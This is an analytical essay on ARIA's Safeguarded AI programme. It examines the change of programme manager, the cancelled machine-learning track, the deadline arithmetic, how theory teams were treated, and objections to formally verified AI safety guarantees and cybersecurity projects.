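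But that manager might also have asked whether AI progress made a new mathematical language less necessary. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, gives examples of what AI can do with existing languages. One team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean.

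Ammann replies in the thesis that existing proof tools were made for people. They store proofs as text files, for example, and often can't keep up with many AI agents working at once. They also don't cover mixtures of software, physics and chance, such as a neural network controlling a power grid. This second limitation is a good reason to keep working on the theory, but it matters less for the cybersecurity projects that now receive more than a third of the budget.

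Those projects could test the bet. In the letter, Ammann tells teams to use whatever AI and tools they can get, so they don't have to wait for ARIA's toolkit or adopt it. If most of them do as well with existing tools, that would count against the new toolkit, at least for software. ARIA could learn more by giving two teams the same target and asking only one to use the toolkit. It would need to do this early, because the projects end in November 2027, a month before the programme does, and final results then would come too late to redirect any money.

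### What the change of manager reveals

Ammann dropped one of Dalrymple's commitments and kept another, but her choices are a poor test of whether he was locked into his thesis. She had helped shape the programme from the start and took part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning selection, so her continued faith in category theory is not an independent judgement of his decision to back it. She had also inherited contracts for the category theory work, and ARIA promised at the handover not to change the toolkit teams' funding or objectives.

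Dalrymple's own views moved further. The Cognitive Revolution podcast quotes him saying that he used to be "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys". According to a summary of its July 2026 episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI use is plausible. He now puts more hope in AI systems that recognise shared ideas of good and form coalitions to defend them, though he still considers proof tools essential.

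The program manager changed his mind about much of his own thesis. The podcast came out after he had left the post, which would fit the idea that managers find it easier to doubt a thesis once they no longer have to run a program based on it. But he may have changed his mind earlier and left for that reason, or the new evidence may not have appeared until 2026. A podcast recorded later can't settle which explanation is right, but notes or emails from his last months as manager could.

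### How much the deadline mattered

When ARIA announced the first cancellation, the programme had about 25 months left, as it is due to finish at the end of 2027. To justify switching, a new route had to be at least *R*/(*R* − *L*) times as productive as the old one, where *R* is the time left and *L* is the delay before the new route produces anything. That threshold was 1.92 for a delay of 12 months and 1.14 for a delay of three months.

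The actual delay depended on where the money went. The toolkit teams already had contracts, so a three-month delay is plausible for them. ARIA planned to start the first cybersecurity projects on 1 September 2026, nine months after the announcement, and a nine-month delay gives a threshold of 1.56.

Dalrymple had less time left than the programme did. He left the post at most about five months after the announcement, although he may not have known in November that he would. If he had counted only results from those five months, a route with a three-month delay would have had to be 2.5 times as good, and one with a 12-month delay would never have been worth starting. If he had given the programme's remaining 20 months a quarter of the weight, the route with a three-month delay would have had to be only 1.43 times as good. He probably gave those months some weight, since he stayed on as an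 adviser.

All of these figures make the switch look harder than it was, because they treat the old route as already producing results when the machine-learning organisation did not exist yet. Suppose it would have needed six months to get going, while the toolkit teams needed three to put the extra money to use. The old route would then have had 19 productive months and the new one 22, so switching would have produced more even if the toolkit were up to about 14% less productive per month. And if Dalrymple was right that he would probably choose nobody, the old route was worth very little.

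The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a deadline stops managers from abandoning work already under way. ARIA let the projects that were running in the first phase of applications finish. The case also gives limited support to ARIA's claim that fixed terms force managers to be decisive. When Dalrymple talked about urgency, he meant the speed of AI and the need to have an effect sooner, not the end of his appointment.

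The procedure seems to have held him back in November. He had already concluded that he would probably reject every applicant, but still planned to complete the selection. ARIA had opened the call in June, partway through the 12 months in which AI models kept exceeding his expectations, so an earlier decision might have saved applicants some work. He doesn't say when he first doubted the plan, so the delay can't be measured, but it ended in one conversation with a colleague who had enough authority to suggest stopping.

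### Whether ARIA cut challengers

ARIA said it made both cancellations because of AI progress outside the programme, not because a performer objected. No team held the £18 million grant when ARIA withdrew it, so nobody lost a contract, but the teams that had written proposals in the first phase lost their chance to win it. Dalrymple predicted that he would choose none of the applicants, and the reason he gave was that the work had become less valuable, not that he expected weak proposals.

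The second phase of applications closed to everyone, regardless of their view of the thesis. ARIA had more discretion over extensions. It considered offering them to a few first-phase teams that had made "exceptional progress" and planned to contact those teams privately. A manager could use that discretion to favour supporters of the thesis, although there is no sign that this happened. ARIA still features one of the cyber-physical teams, led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now testing its ideas with companies.

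The clearest report of teams losing their place comes from John Baez, who helped invent some of the mathematics the programme uses. Many teams of mathematicians had been designing formalisms, and David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to combine them all. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Baez says that Dalrymple had recently changed this plan, and that all but a few teams "have been cut off from the main project" and "can now do whatever they want". The main project would consist of software for programming with category theory, a general theory of how to build systems out of smaller parts, and some example applications.

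If Baez is right, these teams kept their freedom, and apparently their funding, but lost their influence on what the programme builds. This is less severe than termination and would be hard to detect from a list of grants. It also removes a possible source of challenges, because a team outside the main project is less likely to discover that the shared framework doesn't work, or to persuade anyone of it. But Baez was not part of the programme, had spoken to only some of the people in it, and apologised in advance for any errors. He also said that combining every formalism would have been "a huge job", which is a good enough reason to narrow the work.

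By August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The list, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives no reasons for the closures, and a closed project may have reached its planned end. The closures show no obvious split between believers in the thesis and doubters. One closed project took a different approach to AI safety, based on learning theory, but two others had category theory or its diagrams in their titles. Several active projects work on certificates and verification methods that don't appear to depend on category theory.

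A project's closure did not necessarily mean that its leader was out of favour, either. Jade Master co-led a closed project on programming with category theory and, according to Baez, built an example application for the main project. Nobuko Yoshida, who led another closed project, also won funding to check AI systems that analyse business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

In the original thesis, Dalrymple planned to judge theory teams largely by how much they built on one another's work. This encourages cooperation, but it might have worked against a team that found a flaw in the common framework. That team would have little reason to build on the framework, and others might have little use for the team's result. Dalrymple also allowed for "subjective review" and expected teams to change problems every few months as they learned more, which partly makes up for this.

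None of these accounts describes a performer who lost money after disputing the thesis, but most come from ARIA and the rest offer little detail. In August 2025, before the cancellations, someone who worked on the programme called it the part of AI that could realistically improve things in the short to medium term, in a comment under Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). People who still hope for an extension also have little reason to complain in public.

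### Objections to the thesis and Ammann's answers

Dalrymple acknowledged in 2024 that people commonly considered quantitative safety guarantees impossible or impractical. The political part of the plan was the easiest to doubt. It might have required developers to give up as much as 95% of AI's potential value for up to 15 years, and few would do that unless they were sure their rivals would too. Ammann largely concedes this, treating a timely consensus as less likely. Her alternative doesn't need everyone's agreement, because a verified operating system protects its users even if someone else releases a dangerous AI. Dalrymple had also wanted to build this kind of resilience, but as part of the larger agreement.

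Another long-standing objection is that verification takes too much work. Verifying 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the software. Ammann answers that most of the work is in finding proofs, which AI is becoming good at, and that checking them takes little effort. The benchmark results support this for small tasks. ARIA's projects should show whether it also holds for software that people rely on.

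The deepest objection is that a proof covers only what someone wrote down. Suppose engineers prove that a controller has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm if their model is right. If there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, and a 5% chance of harm when it does, the omission alone adds a 1 in 1,000 risk, ten times the proven limit. Faster proofs don't reduce that risk. In the benchmark, the AI models received ready-made specifications. The zlib proof is useful, but the property it establishes would also hold for a program that never compressed anything.

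Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against", and that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard. The first thesis already included some protection, such as having people audit the models and monitoring for events the models did not predict.

The objection is easier to answer in cybersecurity. ARIA argues in its call that an attacker who can only send data to a computer has a limited and, in principle, fully describable set of options, which is not true of a power grid in a storm. To make this argument, ARIA has to exclude attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or measure a device's physical behaviour. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of that cost.

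The call also provides £2–3 million for an independent red team, whose job is to break what the other teams have proved secure. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one week of attacks, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. If the attackers keep getting in through gaps in the specifications, that will be evidence against the route itself, from a team that ARIA pays to find it. The short cycles also mean that a team loses little time by changing its target. But ARIA's programme team has to approve each new target, and after repeated break-ins it could steer teams towards software that is easier to specify. Their success rate would then rise even if nobody had solved the problem the attackers found.
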